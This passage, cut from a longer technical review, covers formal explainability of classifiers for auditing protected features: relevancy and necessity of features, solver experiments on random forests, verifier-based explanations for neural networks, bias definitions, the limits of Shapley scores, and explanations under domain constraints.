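| Twonorm | 20 | 2 | 94% | 0.3 | 10.6 | 25 | 2,606 |
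| Vowel | 13 | 11 | 98% | 4.1 | 5.7 | 19 | 56 |

The running time depends on the time per guess as well as the number of guesses. A "no" answer took about 2 milliseconds per guess on Kr-vs-kp, a set of chess endgames, and about 100 on Vowel. The Vowel forest has more than four times as many nodes and, with 11 classes, a much longer encoding.

The QBF solvers often timed out on these forests. DepQBF reached the 1,200-second limit on 262 of the 323 queries it started, and CAQE did so on 244 of 489. Neither solver answered any queries on Texture, and neither finished all the queries for any of the 18 datasets in five hours.

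The loop's running times are encouraging for forests of this size, but they come from one set of experiments with at most 40 features. The target features were chosen at random, so the share of relevant ones doesn't measure how often protected features are relevant.

### Why a "no" takes longer

On 16 of the 18 datasets, showing that a feature was irrelevant took more guesses than showing that one was relevant. One witness set is enough to prove relevance, but proving irrelevance takes at least one guess for each minimal sufficient explanation and one for each contrastive explanation, as with monotone classifiers.

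We can also use the number of guesses to bound the number of explanations. On Kr-vs-kp, a "no" answer took 11,261 guesses on average, so those inputs had, on average, at most that many explanations of both kinds combined. With 36 features, there could in principle be billions of explanations, and the search is feasible because these forests have far fewer.

The two exceptions are Collins and Ionosphere. On Ionosphere, 98% of the answers were "yes", so the averages for "no" come from only about four queries. The 62-second average for Texture comes from about six queries.

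Some "no" answers concern features that no tree tests. On five datasets, including Kr-vs-kp, these were the only "no" answers that DepQBF gave. Reading through the trees settles such cases immediately, but the published guess-and-check loop still has to go through all the explanations. An auditor should therefore first list the features that the forest tests and run the search only for those.

### Certifying a "no"

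Huang and colleagues motivate relevancy with European rules on sensitive features such as age, gender and ethnic origin, and argue that an explanation containing such a feature would be a violation. A lender who wants to show that it has complied therefore needs a "no". A "yes" comes with a witness set that anyone can check, but for a "no" the loop simply returns "false". It could return more, because the run contains all the parts of a proof:

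- For each "include" clause, an input that shows the guessed set to be insufficient. One run of the forest confirms it.
- For each "leave out" clause, the solver's proof that the remaining set is sufficient. Many SAT solvers can write out such proofs, and independent programs can check them.
- A final proof that no set containing t satisfies all the clauses.

An auditor could check this file without trusting the lender's software, except for the translation of the forest into clauses. The file would have one entry per guess, so a typical "no" on Kr-vs-kp would need thousands of entries. In the worst case the file would be exponentially long, which is consistent with there being no known short proof of irrelevance. Huang and colleagues did not produce such certificates.

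If a search runs out of time, it remains unknown whether t is relevant. Searches tend to take longest when t is irrelevant, so the answers an auditor loses to a time limit are mostly "no" answers.

### Boosted trees

The loop needs only a sufficiency check, so it should extend to boosted trees. Huang and colleagues point to a 2022 paper by Ignatiev, Izza, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, who compute explanations for tree ensembles with a MaxSAT solver. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all compulsory clauses while maximising the total weight of the optional clauses it satisfies.

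This suits boosted trees because the leaf scores can serve as weights. The solver searches the inputs that agree with v on S for the one where another class has the largest lead over the predicted class. If that lead is negative, S is sufficient. Using this check in the loop would give a relevancy algorithm for boosted trees, but no experiment with it seems to have been published.

### Explanations within a distance

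For neural networks, the sufficiency check is the bottleneck. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, put the limit for exact explanations at a few tens of ReLU units. They handle larger networks by checking whether a set S fixes the prediction for all inputs within a distance ε of v, rather than for all inputs.

Existing tools called neural network verifiers can check whether a set of features S is sufficient within distance ε of an input v. They search for an *adversarial example*, an input close to v that gets a different class, and either find one or prove that none exists. If a verifier proves that none exists within distance ε while the features in S keep their values from v, S is sufficient within that distance.

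Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distance-Restricted Explanations* that monotonicity and the duality with contrastive explanations still hold under this restriction. The witness-set lemma and the correctness proof for the guess-and-check loop use only monotonicity, so they also carry over. In principle, one can decide relevancy within a distance by running the loop with a verifier.

The answer can differ from the unrestricted one. Both papers use a classifier with three real-valued features that predicts 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only minimal sufficient explanation is {1, 2, 3}, because a large enough change to any one feature can change the prediction.

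Now suppose that the changes to the three features may add up to at most 1. If x1 stays at 1, then x2 + x3 is at most 3, which is below 4·x1, so {1} is sufficient. But changing x1 alone to 0 or 2 changes the prediction. The only explanation is therefore {1}, and features 2 and 3 are now irrelevant.

### How far this has got on networks

Huang and Marques-Silva tested 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. They computed one explanation at each of two distances for three points per network. Each explanation takes five calls to the verifier Marabou. They note that they could have listed all the explanations, but they did not.

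It might be feasible to decide relevancy for these networks. Five features have only 32 subsets, so checking each subset once would determine which features of an input are relevant, as long as the verifier completed every check.

Izza and colleagues went on to explain image classifiers with up to about 10,000 neurons for handwritten digits and about 95,000 for traffic signs. Testing one pixel at a time takes 784 verifier calls for a digit and 1,024 for a traffic sign. Their algorithm, SwiftXplain, tests groups of pixels in parallel. On two convolutional networks where the one-at-a-time method exceeded its four-hour limit, SwiftXplain used 60 processor cores and took an average of 74 minutes to find one explanation on one network and 85 minutes on the other. They list relevancy among the questions for future work.

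Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, come closest to answering it. They mention the question of whether a sensitive feature can occur in some explanation, and give an algorithm that lists both kinds of explanation. In their experiments they stopped after 100 contrastive explanations per image, which took an average of 253 seconds for a traffic-sign network and 7,133 seconds for a digit network.

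Every feature in a contrastive explanation is relevant. For one traffic sign, the 100 explanations contained 160 pixels, so all 160 are relevant within the chosen distance. The relevance of the other 864 pixels remains unknown, because a pixel missing from the first 100 explanations could occur in a later one.

Apart from such partial lists, no published work appears to decide relevancy for a neural network of any size, unless the network is monotone like the deep lattice networks above. More recent papers focus on finding one explanation faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) simplifies the network and refines it where necessary, and *Slice and Explain* (2026) splits the input domain. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the similarity between successive verifier calls, which differ only in the features they free. A relevancy search makes the same kind of calls,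 so it could benefit too.

The number of calls remains a problem. On the largest traffic-sign network, Izza and colleagues measured an average of 96 seconds per call. At that speed, the 11,261 guesses for a "no" answer on Kr-vs-kp would take more than 12 days, even with one call per guess. An image also has many more features than a chess position.

Faster verifiers that only bound a network's outputs are of limited help in deciding relevancy. *FAME* (2026) uses guaranteed bounds to find sufficient sets, which may not be minimal. To show that a feature t is relevant, such bounds could prove that a set W is sufficient, and an ordinary adversarial attack could show that W \ {t} is not. Showing that t is irrelevant requires a definite result for every guessed W. If the bounds are too loose to prove a set sufficient and the attack finds no counterexample, the question stays open.

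*FAME* also calls the features outside its sufficient set "irrelevant", but in a weaker sense than the one used here. It means that this set does not need them, and they may still occur in other explanations.

### What a distance does to the answer

An auditor who finds a feature irrelevant within one distance cannot assume that it is irrelevant within others. In the example with three real-valued features, increasing the distance makes irrelevant features relevant. Increasing it can also make a relevant feature irrelevant, as in a three-feature classifier constructed by Izza and colleagues. At distance 1, its minimal sufficient explanations are {2} and {1, 3}. At distance 1.5, changing feature 1 alone or feature 3 alone can change the prediction, so the only explanation is {1, 3} and feature 2 is irrelevant.

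The restriction makes sense for images, where a small change to every pixel leaves a picture that looks the same, but it works badly for yes/no features. The image experiments limit how much each pixel may change, and under a limit of 0.1 a feature with the values 0 and 1 can never change. If gender is coded this way, it is irrelevant to every decision, however the network uses it. A verifier that treats gender as a real number would instead test values such as 0.1, which no applicant has.

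Counting how many features change, instead of how far they move, avoids this. Switching gender from 0 to 1 then counts as one change, and if all the features may change, the question is the same as the unrestricted one.

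## Auditing a decision for a protected feature

Gender is relevant to a refusal if it occurs in some explanation of that refusal. This shows that the model uses gender for at least some possible applicants, but this applicant might have been refused whatever her gender.

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, start from a list of *protected* features, which a decision should not depend on, such as gender, ethnicity or postcode. They define two kinds of bias:

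- A decision is *biased* if some other input gets a different decision and disagrees with the first input only on protected features.
- A classifier is *biased* if at least one of its decisions is biased.

They then prove two theorems about minimal sufficient explanations:

- A decision is biased exactly when each of its minimal sufficient explanations contains at least one protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a minimal sufficient explanation that contains a protected feature.

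The proof of the first theorem resembles the one-feature test for necessity. A decision is unbiased exactly when the unprotected features together are sufficient for it, and the deletion procedure then finds a minimal sufficient explanation that uses only those features. The proof of the second theorem uses the facts that a protected feature in an explanation is relevant to that decision, and that a feature relevant to some decision is necessary for some decision.

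With a single protected feature, a decision is therefore biased exactly when the feature is necessary, and a classifier is biased exactly when the feature is useful. With several protected features, a decision can be biased even if none of them is necessary. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown, where gender and hometown are protected.

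Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. The college admits him, and the minimal sufficient explanations are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}. Changing only his gender or only his hometown doesn't change the decision, but changing both gets him rejected. The decision is therefore biased, which an auditor who tested one protected feature at a time would miss.

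Lisa has good grades, passed the exam, and is a woman from a rich hometown. The explanations for her admission are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The first contains no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased. The second contains her hometown, which is protected, so the classifier is biased.

### Three applicants with the same decision

The second admissions classifier in the paper has one protected feature, the hometown. It admits applicants who meet at least one of these conditions:

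- They passed the exam, are applying for the first time, and have good grades or work experience.
- They passed the exam, have applied before, and come from a rich hometown.
- They have good grades and work experience, and come from a rich hometown.

Scott, Robin and April all passed the exam and have good grades and work experience, and the classifier admits all three. In the table, E stands for the exam, F for being a first-time applicant, G for grades, W for work experience and R for the hometown:

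| | Scott | Robin | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicant | no | yes | yes |
| Rich hometown | yes | yes | no |
| Explanations with R | {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {E, F, R}, {G, W, R} | {E, G, R}, {E, W, R}, {G, W, R} | none |
| Explanations without R | none | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} |
| Hometown is | necessary | relevant, not necessary | irrelevant |

Scott's admission is biased because he would be rejected if he came from a poorer town, but Robin's is unbiased. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains that if only some of a decision's explanations contain a protected feature, the decision is unbiased but the classifier is certain to make a biased decision about someone else, in this case Scott.

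Robin and April differ only in their hometown, and both are admitted, yet the hometown is relevant to Robin's admission and irrelevant to April's. The two decisions must be either both biased or both unbiased, because the definition of bias compares all inputs that share the same unprotected features. Whether a decision is biased therefore depends only on those features. In this classifier, the hometown determines the outcome for six of the 16 combinations of unprotected features.

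*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the test beyond single decisions by giving a logical description of all the biased decisions a classifier can make. For the college that admitted Bob, a decision is biased exactly when the applicant has good grades and failed the exam.

### Testing for bias on a compiled classifier

Darwiche and Hirth compile the classifier into a Decision-DNNF, a d-DNNF circuit in which every "or" gate branches on a single feature. From this circuit they build another one, which represents the "or" of all the minimal sufficient explanations of a decision. For an input of class 1, the construction has two steps:

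1. Every "or" gate has the form "(x and A) or (not x and B)". Add "A and B" as a third option.
2. Replace every condition that the input does not meet with 0.

The resulting circuit can represent exponentially many explanations, but building it takes linear time. To test the decision for bias, one replaces every remaining condition on an unprotected feature with 1. The decision is biased if the circuit does not then always equal 1. Scott's circuit reduces to "comes from a rich hometown", so the decision about him is biased. Robin's reduces to 1, so the decision about Robin is not. This check also takes linear time.

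The same circuit determines whether the feature is relevant, but this is harder to check. April's circuit mentions her hometown although none of her explanations does, so finding a feature in the circuit doesn't prove that it is relevant. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the classifier is biased if fixing the feature at its two values gives circuits that are not equivalent, which happens exactly when the feature is relevant. Checking this condition is NP-hard in general, since free decision diagrams are a special case of Decision-DNNFs.

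### Does an explanation with a protected feature break the law?

Huang and colleagues regard an explanation that contains a sensitive feature as a violation of European rules. They cite texts from 2016, 2019 and 2021, but no particular provision.

In the hiring version of the running example, the model rejects a young woman with neither a top degree nor work experience. Gender is relevant to this decision because it appears in the explanation {1, 3}, even though the model would also reject a man with her other attributes.

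The best case for the claim is that {1, 3} describes a rule the model follows. The model rejects every woman without the degree, whatever her experience, but hires men without the degree if they have experience. This is strong evidence against the model, but not evidence that this applicant would have been hired if she were a man.

The law determines what counts as a violation. If it forbids decisions that depend on gender, the claim counts too many decisions as violations, including this one. If it forbids any use of gender by the model, one explanation that includes gender proves a violation, but a decision without such an explanation doesn't show that the model complies. For example, age (feature 2) is irrelevant to this rejection, but if the same woman had a top degree, the model would hire her only because she is young.

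The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 restricts the processing of data about ethnic origin whether or not the data affect the outcome, while the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination by comparing how a person is treated with how someone of another origin would be treated in a comparable situation. The directive's definition comes close to Darwiche and Hirth's definition of a biased decision, if the unprotected features are taken to describe the situation. The directive also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion, such as a feature correlated with a protected one, puts one group at a disadvantage.

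The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and admission to education. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require a test for relevancy or necessity. A minimal sufficient explanation could be part of the explanation given under Article 86, but the article does not require one, and it does not make naming a protected feature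 an offence in itself.

### What each finding supports

For a single protected feature t, the possible findings justify different conclusions:

| Finding | About this decision | About the model |
|---|---|---|
| t is necessary | Changing t alone can change it | It uses t |
| t is relevant but not necessary | Changing t alone cannot change it, but t belongs to some minimal set of changes that can | It uses t for someone else |
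| t is irrelevant but useful | If freeing t and some other features can change it, freeing the others is enough | It uses t for someone else |
| t is not useful | t plays no part | It would make the same predictions without t |

The questions behind these findings also differ in cost:

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Cost of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Would this decision change if protected features changed? | One changed input | One sufficiency check with only the protected features free |
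| Does the model ever use t? | Two inputs that differ only in t | NP-complete for DNF classifiers |
| Does t occur in some explanation of this decision? | A witness set, plus an input that shows it fails without t | In P for decision trees, Σ2P-complete for DNF classifiers |

The sufficiency check in the first row usually requires few model runs. With two genders, six age bands and ten ethnic groups, there are 120 combinations to run, however complicated the model is. Running all of them proves the answer, whether it is yes or no. Checking 10,000 past decisions this way takes 1.2 million runs, which is manageable for most models. The number of combinations becomes unmanageable only when there are many protected features.

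A single SAT call can check whether a random forest ever uses the protected feature t. The call encodes two copies of the forest that take the same value for every feature except t and must predict different classes. If the solver proves that no such pair of inputs exists, t is irrelevant to every decision the forest can make. An auditor should make this call before searching for a witness set, because that search could take thousands of guesses to show that t is irrelevant to just one decision.

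### How Shapley scores work

Most auditors would start by running a tool such as SHAP and looking at the protected feature's score, rather than with sufficient sets. SHAP approximates *Shapley values*, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among the players.

For an input v and a set S of features, let φ(S) be the average prediction over all inputs that agree with v on S, with every input equally likely. The score of feature i is the average amount by which φ changes when i is fixed at its value in v, over all orders in which the m features can be fixed one by one:

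score(i) = Σ over sets S without i of |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × (φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S))

Suppose a classifier predicts 1 if x1 = 1 or x2 = 1, and the input is (1, 0). The average prediction is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with only x1 fixed at 1, 1/2 with only x2 fixed at 0, and 1 with both fixed.

| Order | Change from fixing x1 | Change from fixing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | +1/4 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
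| Average (score) | +3/8 | −1/8 |

The only minimal sufficient explanation is {1}, so feature 2 is irrelevant, but its score is not 0. In the running example, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) gives these scores:

| Feature | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top university) | −3/8 | necessary |
| 2 (young) | +1/12 | irrelevant |
| 3 (male) | −1/12 | relevant |
| 4 (work experience) | −1/8 | relevant |

Age and gender get scores of the same size, although gender occurs in an explanation and age doesn't.

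### Irrelevant features with high scores, relevant ones with none

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, searched classifiers with a few yes/no features for cases where Shapley scores conflict with feature relevancy. One such classifier predicts x2 if x1 = 1, and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1), feature 3 is irrelevant but has a Shapley score of 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), the explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so feature 1 is relevant, but its score is 0. Fixing x1 raises the average prediction when only x2 is already fixed and lowers it by the same amount when only x3 is, so the two effects cancel.

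They also explain the difference. Once a set S is sufficient, fixing more features leaves the average unchanged, so the whole score comes from sets that are not sufficient, while relevancy depends on when a set becomes sufficient.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such conflicts occur with arbitrarily many features. An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts 1 if x4 = 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 equal 1. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has class 0, and its only explanation is {1, 2, 3}. Changing any one of these three features changes the prediction, but each scores −0.12, while the irrelevant feature 4 scores 0.17.

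A necessary feature can also score 0. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 if x1 = 1 and the other three features are all equal, or if x1 = 0 and they are not. Changing x1 reverses every prediction this classifier makes. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the average prediction with x1 free is always 1/2. With x1 fixed at 1, it depends on how many of the other features are already fixed:

| Other features already fixed | Average with x1 free | Average with x1 = 1 | Change |
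|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |

The formula gives the four rows equal weight, so the score of feature 1 is 0. If feature 1 were gender, an auditor who relied on the score for this decision would miss that gender decides it, although two runs of the model would show this. Looking at more decisions would help, because the score of feature 1 is 1/3 or −1/3 for 12 of the 16 possible inputs.

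### How common the conflicts are

Two yes/no features give few enough cases to count by hand. The 14 non-constant classifiers give 56 combinations of classifier and input. In 16 of these, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score, always with classifiers like "x1 or x2" that classify one input differently from the other three. No relevant feature scores 0, and no irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, so these worse conflicts need at least three features.

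For larger odd numbers of features n, the *Refutation* paper shows that at least 2^(2^((n − 1)/2)) − 2 classifiers have a relevant feature that scores 0 for some input. For nine yes/no features, that is at least 65,534 of the 2^512 (about 10^154) possible classifiers. The paper presents its constructions as grounds for "ample confidence" that the number of affected classifiers is significant, but the bound, which Huang and Marques-Silva themselves call fairly loose, is too small to indicate much about the share of classifiers affected.

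Counts over all possible classifiers do not predict how trained ones behave, since most functions on nine features look like random noise. The paper reports that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023. It also recommends reading the public reviews. Anyone can recompute the individual examples, so they do not depend on any reviewer's judgement.

### Two measures, two questions

One could argue that these conflicts don't refute Shapley scores, because the scores were never meant to measure relevancy. A score describes how far knowing a feature's value moves the average prediction, whereas relevancy concerns what is needed to guarantee the prediction.

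The general construction in the *Refutation* paper illustrates this. Suppose a model always treats a man at least as well as a woman with the same other attributes, and sometimes better. It rejects a particular man. By the lemma for monotone classifiers, his gender is irrelevant to the rejection, because being male can't help guarantee it. His gender also has a positive score, because being male raises the average prediction. An auditor might want to know both facts.

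Huang and Marques-Silva answer that the scores' advocates promised more. They quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which states that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The disagreement is about what "influence" means. Under uniform inputs, the promise holds if "no influence" means that the feature is not useful, since fixing such a feature never changes the average prediction. It fails if "no influence" means that the feature is irrelevant to the decision at hand, as in "x1 or x2".

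The reply justifies using the scores to describe averages, but not to test for bias. A decision can be biased even when the score is 0, as in the classifier where feature 1 reverses every prediction. Conversely, age in the hiring example has a non-zero score, although changing it would not alter the rejection.

An auditor who uses SHAP has a further problem, because the software only approximates Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP with exact Shapley values on decision trees trained on six small datasets with yes/no features. They drew SHAP's background data uniformly, so that both calculations made the same assumptions. SHAP never reproduced the exact values. It ranked the features correctly for 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%, and for about 30% of the inputs it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. The datasets are artificial benchmarks with at most ten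 features, so the error rates may differ on real data.

### Scores that respect relevancy

One way to repair the scores is to replace φ in the formula with Huang and Marques-Silva's function, which is 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 if it is not. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so no term can be negative. A term is positive exactly when S ∪ {t} is sufficient and S is not, which makes S ∪ {t} a witness set for t. The new score of t is therefore 0 if t is irrelevant and positive if t is relevant.

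The new score is the share of all orders in which t completes the guarantee. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 0), feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the running example, feature 1 scores 2/3, features 3 and 4 score 1/6 each, and feature 2 scores 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose a simpler alternative, which resembles the explanatory importance defined earlier for decision trees but gives more weight to smaller explanations. Irrelevant features again score 0, but computing the scores requires listing all the minimal sufficient explanations.

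Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a score that is 0 for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one could be used to decide relevancy. Relevancy is NP-complete for d-DNNF circuits, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a score for them unless P = NP, even though exact Shapley values take polynomial time. For DNF classifiers, relevancy is Σ2P-complete, so computing such a score is at least that hard.

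The rejected applicant still can't tell from a repaired score whether the model treated her differently because she is a woman. Her gender gets a score of 1/6, even though the model would have rejected a man with the same record.

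## Relevance when some inputs cannot occur

The results so far all assume that every combination of feature values is possible. In practice, many can't occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Excluding these impossible inputs can make a feature relevant even though the model never uses it, or unnecessary even though it is the only feature the model uses.

### Two features that always agree

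Suppose x1 is an applicant's group and x2 is the applicant's district. Everyone in group 1 lives in district 1, and everyone in group 0 lives in district 0, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur. A set of features is sufficient *under the constraint* if every input that can occur and agrees with v on the set has class c. The other definitions stay the same.

For a model that outputs x2, the only minimal sufficient explanation at the input (1, 1) is {2} if all inputs are possible. If a constraint guarantees that x2 = 1 whenever x1 = 1, {1} is also a minimal sufficient explanation. Feature 1 is then relevant, although the model does not use it.

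If the model outputs x1 instead, the group is necessary without the constraint. With the constraint, {2} is also sufficient, so the group is no longer necessary.

The two models agree on both possible inputs, so any definition that considers only possible inputs gives the same result for both. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, require that explanations not depend on what the classifier predicts for impossible inputs, and they treat the classifier as undefined there.

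Relevancy under a constraint therefore depends on what can be deduced from the data as well as on what the model computes. An auditor could find the group relevant for a lender whose model uses only districts. A lender whose model uses only the group could correctly report that the group is not necessary for any decision.

Counting all inputs avoids both results, but the answer then depends on predictions for inputs such as (1, 0) that do not appear in the training data. Those predictions start to matter if people move and the agreement ends.

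### Where the one-feature test goes wrong

Gorji and Rubin's main example is a company that shortlists graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic (L), knowledge representation (K), probability (P) and artificial intelligence (A). The university has three rules:

- Every student takes probability or logic.
- Artificial intelligence requires probability.
- Knowledge representation requires artificial intelligence or logic.

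The model shortlists a student who took only P and A. Without the rules, the only minimal sufficient explanation is that she took P and A but not L, so P is necessary. The one-feature test confirms this, because the model rejects a student who took only A. But no such student can exist, since A requires P. Under the rules, the only minimal sufficient explanation is that she took A but not L, so P is irrelevant.

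Requiring the changed input to be a possible one corrects the test. The proof of the necessity theorem then still works, because adding features to a set that is sufficient under a constraint keeps it sufficient. The amended test takes one run of the classifier and one check of the constraint for each value of t. The witness-set lemma, the duality with contrastive explanations and the guess-and-check loop also remain valid under a constraint, as they do under a distance limit.

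When some inputs cannot occur, a relevant feature need not be useful. The proof that relevant features are useful changes t in some input to the value t has in v, but the resulting input may be impossible. In the district model, x1 is relevant even though it never changes any prediction. An auditor who accepts the constraint can no longer conclude that a feature is irrelevant because the model doesn't read it.

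Darwiche and Hirth's bias test has a similar weakness. If only possible inputs are considered, no decision by the model that uses group counts as biased, because no two possible applicants differ in group alone.

### Moving the constraint into the classifier

Gorji and Rubin reduce the constrained problem to the ordinary one. To explain a decision of class c, they assign class c to every impossible input and then explain the resulting classifier as if all inputs could occur. An impossible input then cannot prevent a set of features from being sufficient.

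For the input (1, 1), this turns both two-feature models into "x1 or x2". Giving impossible inputs the opposite class may seem just as natural, but it produces the longest explanations:

| Treatment of (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Model outputs x2 | Model outputs x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's prediction | {2} | {1} |
| Give them the class of (1, 1) | {1} and {2} | {1} and {2} |
| Give them the other class | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

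Gorji and Rubin prove that every explanation found without the constraint contains one found with it, so the shortest explanation never gets longer. The number of explanations can increase or decrease. In the 2021 preprint of their paper, they explain a decision tree's prediction that X has won a game of noughts and crosses. The prediction has 8 explanations without constraints, 11 if no square can hold both symbols, and 46 if the players must also take turns.

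### How hard relevancy becomes

No published result appears to give the complexity of deciding relevancy or necessity under constraints, but some answers follow from results about other questions. Necessity remains easy to decide with the amended test whenever the constraint is easy to check. The difficulty of deciding relevancy depends on the form of the constraint.

If the constraint is a small decision tree, one can attach a copy of the model's tree to each leaf where the constraint holds and assign class c to the other leaves. The path-set algorithm then works on the combined tree, so deciding relevancy remains in P.

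Relevancy for decision trees is also in P when the constraints are made of clauses with at most two conditions, such as "over 50 implies over 30" or the agreement between group and district. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) shows that listing all the contrastive explanations of a tree's decision still takes polynomial time under such constraints, and the result for relevancy follows by duality.

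The path set of a leaf now contains every condition of the input that clashes with the path, either directly or through a constraint. In the district model, the path to class 0 requires x2 = 0, which clashes with x2 = 1 and, through the constraint, with x1 = 1. The path set is {1, 2}, so both features are relevant. The *Theories* page of PyXAI's documentation describes how the library builds in constraints that follow from feature types.

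*Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* shows that, under arbitrary constraints, finding even one minimal sufficient explanation of a tree's decision is NP-hard. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is even harder, according to a short argument that has not been peer reviewed.

*Theorem.* For decision trees with constraints in conjunctive normal form, relevancy is Σ2P-complete.

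*Proof.* The general upper bound still applies if we also check that the input refuting W \ {t} is possible. For hardness, take any DNF classifier D and an input v that D assigns to class 1. Build a tree that predicts 1 for v and 0 for every other input. This tree needs one test per feature. Let the possible inputs be v and all inputs that D assigns to class 0.

A set S is sufficient for the tree's decision exactly when no possible input of class 0 agrees with v on S, which means that no input of class 0 under D does. The tree with the constraint and D without it therefore have the same sufficient sets for v, and the same relevant features. To write the constraint as clauses, take each rule of D with each feature i, and require that the rule fails or that feature i has its value in v. ∎

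The DNF classifier from the earlier hardness proof, which has 301 features and 600 rules, gives a tree with 603 nodes and a constraint with 180,600 clauses. The difficulty now comes from the constraint, which describes the inputs that can occur, rather than from the model.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) reach a similar conclusion for constraints that no short formula describes, such as which pixel patterns are images of digits. For these, practitioners train a second model, an *out-of-distribution detector*, to recognise realistic inputs. They prove that the complexity of explaining a model together with its detector is dominated by the complexity of explaining the detector. Even if a small decision tree can tell 0s from 1s, finding a sufficient set over realistic images can be NP-hard, because the detector may have to be a neural network.

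They also ask when a single model can both classify inputs and detect which inputs can occur. Decision trees and neural networks can efficiently incorporate a detector of the same model type, but linear classifiers cannot, assuming P ≠ NP. They analyze smallest sufficient sets, smallest changes and counting, but not relevancy.

### Superfluous explanations

Removing impossible inputs can create many explanations that reveal little about the model. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives an extreme case in which the model simply outputs feature n. In every possible input, feature n equals 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the other features equal 1.

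Take 21 features, all equal to 1. Without the constraint, the only minimal sufficient explanation is {21}. With it, any ten of the other 20 features force feature 21 to be 1, which adds 184,756 explanations and makes all 21 features relevant. (The published count is higher because it chooses the sets from all n features instead of n − 1.)

Cooper and Amgoud trace the problem to ignored dependencies between explanations. To remove the surplus, they compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of possible inputs that share the explanation's values. They define three kinds:

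- A *coverage-based* explanation is a sufficient set such that no other sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and more.
- A *minimal* coverage-based explanation is one from which no feature can be dropped without losing this status.
- A *preferred* explanation is a minimal one chosen to represent all those with the same coverage.

In one example, a model predicts 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are each sufficient for the prediction. The explanation {woman} covers all women and {pregnant} covers only pregnant women, so {woman} is the only coverage-based explanation. In the example with 21 features, only {21} remains.

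In the group and district example, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} all cover exactly the input (1, 1), so coverage does not distinguish between them. All three are coverage-based explanations, and {1} and {2} are minimal. Either {1} or {2} can be the preferred explanation, so an auditor who sees only that explanation may be told about the group or the district, depending on which one the software picks.

Coverage can even favour a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from the north and south districts, and the residents of those two districts are exactly the members of one group. For an applicant from the north, "lives in the north" is sufficient for refusal, but "belongs to the group" is also sufficient and covers more people. The only coverage-based explanation is therefore group membership, which the model does not use. This explanation is misleading about how the model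 works, but it may be what an investigator of indirect discrimination wants to know.

### The price of comparing coverage

Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is Π2P-complete. The test must check, for every rival set, that some possible input shows it is not sufficient or that it doesn't cover more. This gives the problem the "for all, there exists" form typical of Π2P. Testing for minimal or preferred coverage-based sets is equally hard, whereas SAT calls are enough to test an ordinary minimal sufficient explanation.

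The algorithm for finding a coverage-based explanation starts with all n features and repeatedly switches to a sufficient set that covers strictly more, until there is none. Each switch shortens the list of feature values that the current set implies, so n rounds are enough. Reducing the result to a minimal or preferred explanation takes at most 2n further SAT calls.

Cooper and Amgoud compare the kinds of explanation by seven properties. All of them guarantee that every decision has an explanation, that no explanation is empty and that none breaks a constraint. The table shows the other four. "Coherent" means that no possible input fits the explanations of two different classes:

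| Kind of explanation | No superfluous feature | Coherent | None strictly implied by another | No two with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient under the constraint | yes | yes | no | no |
| Coverage-based | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimal coverage-based | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Preferred | yes | yes | yes | yes |
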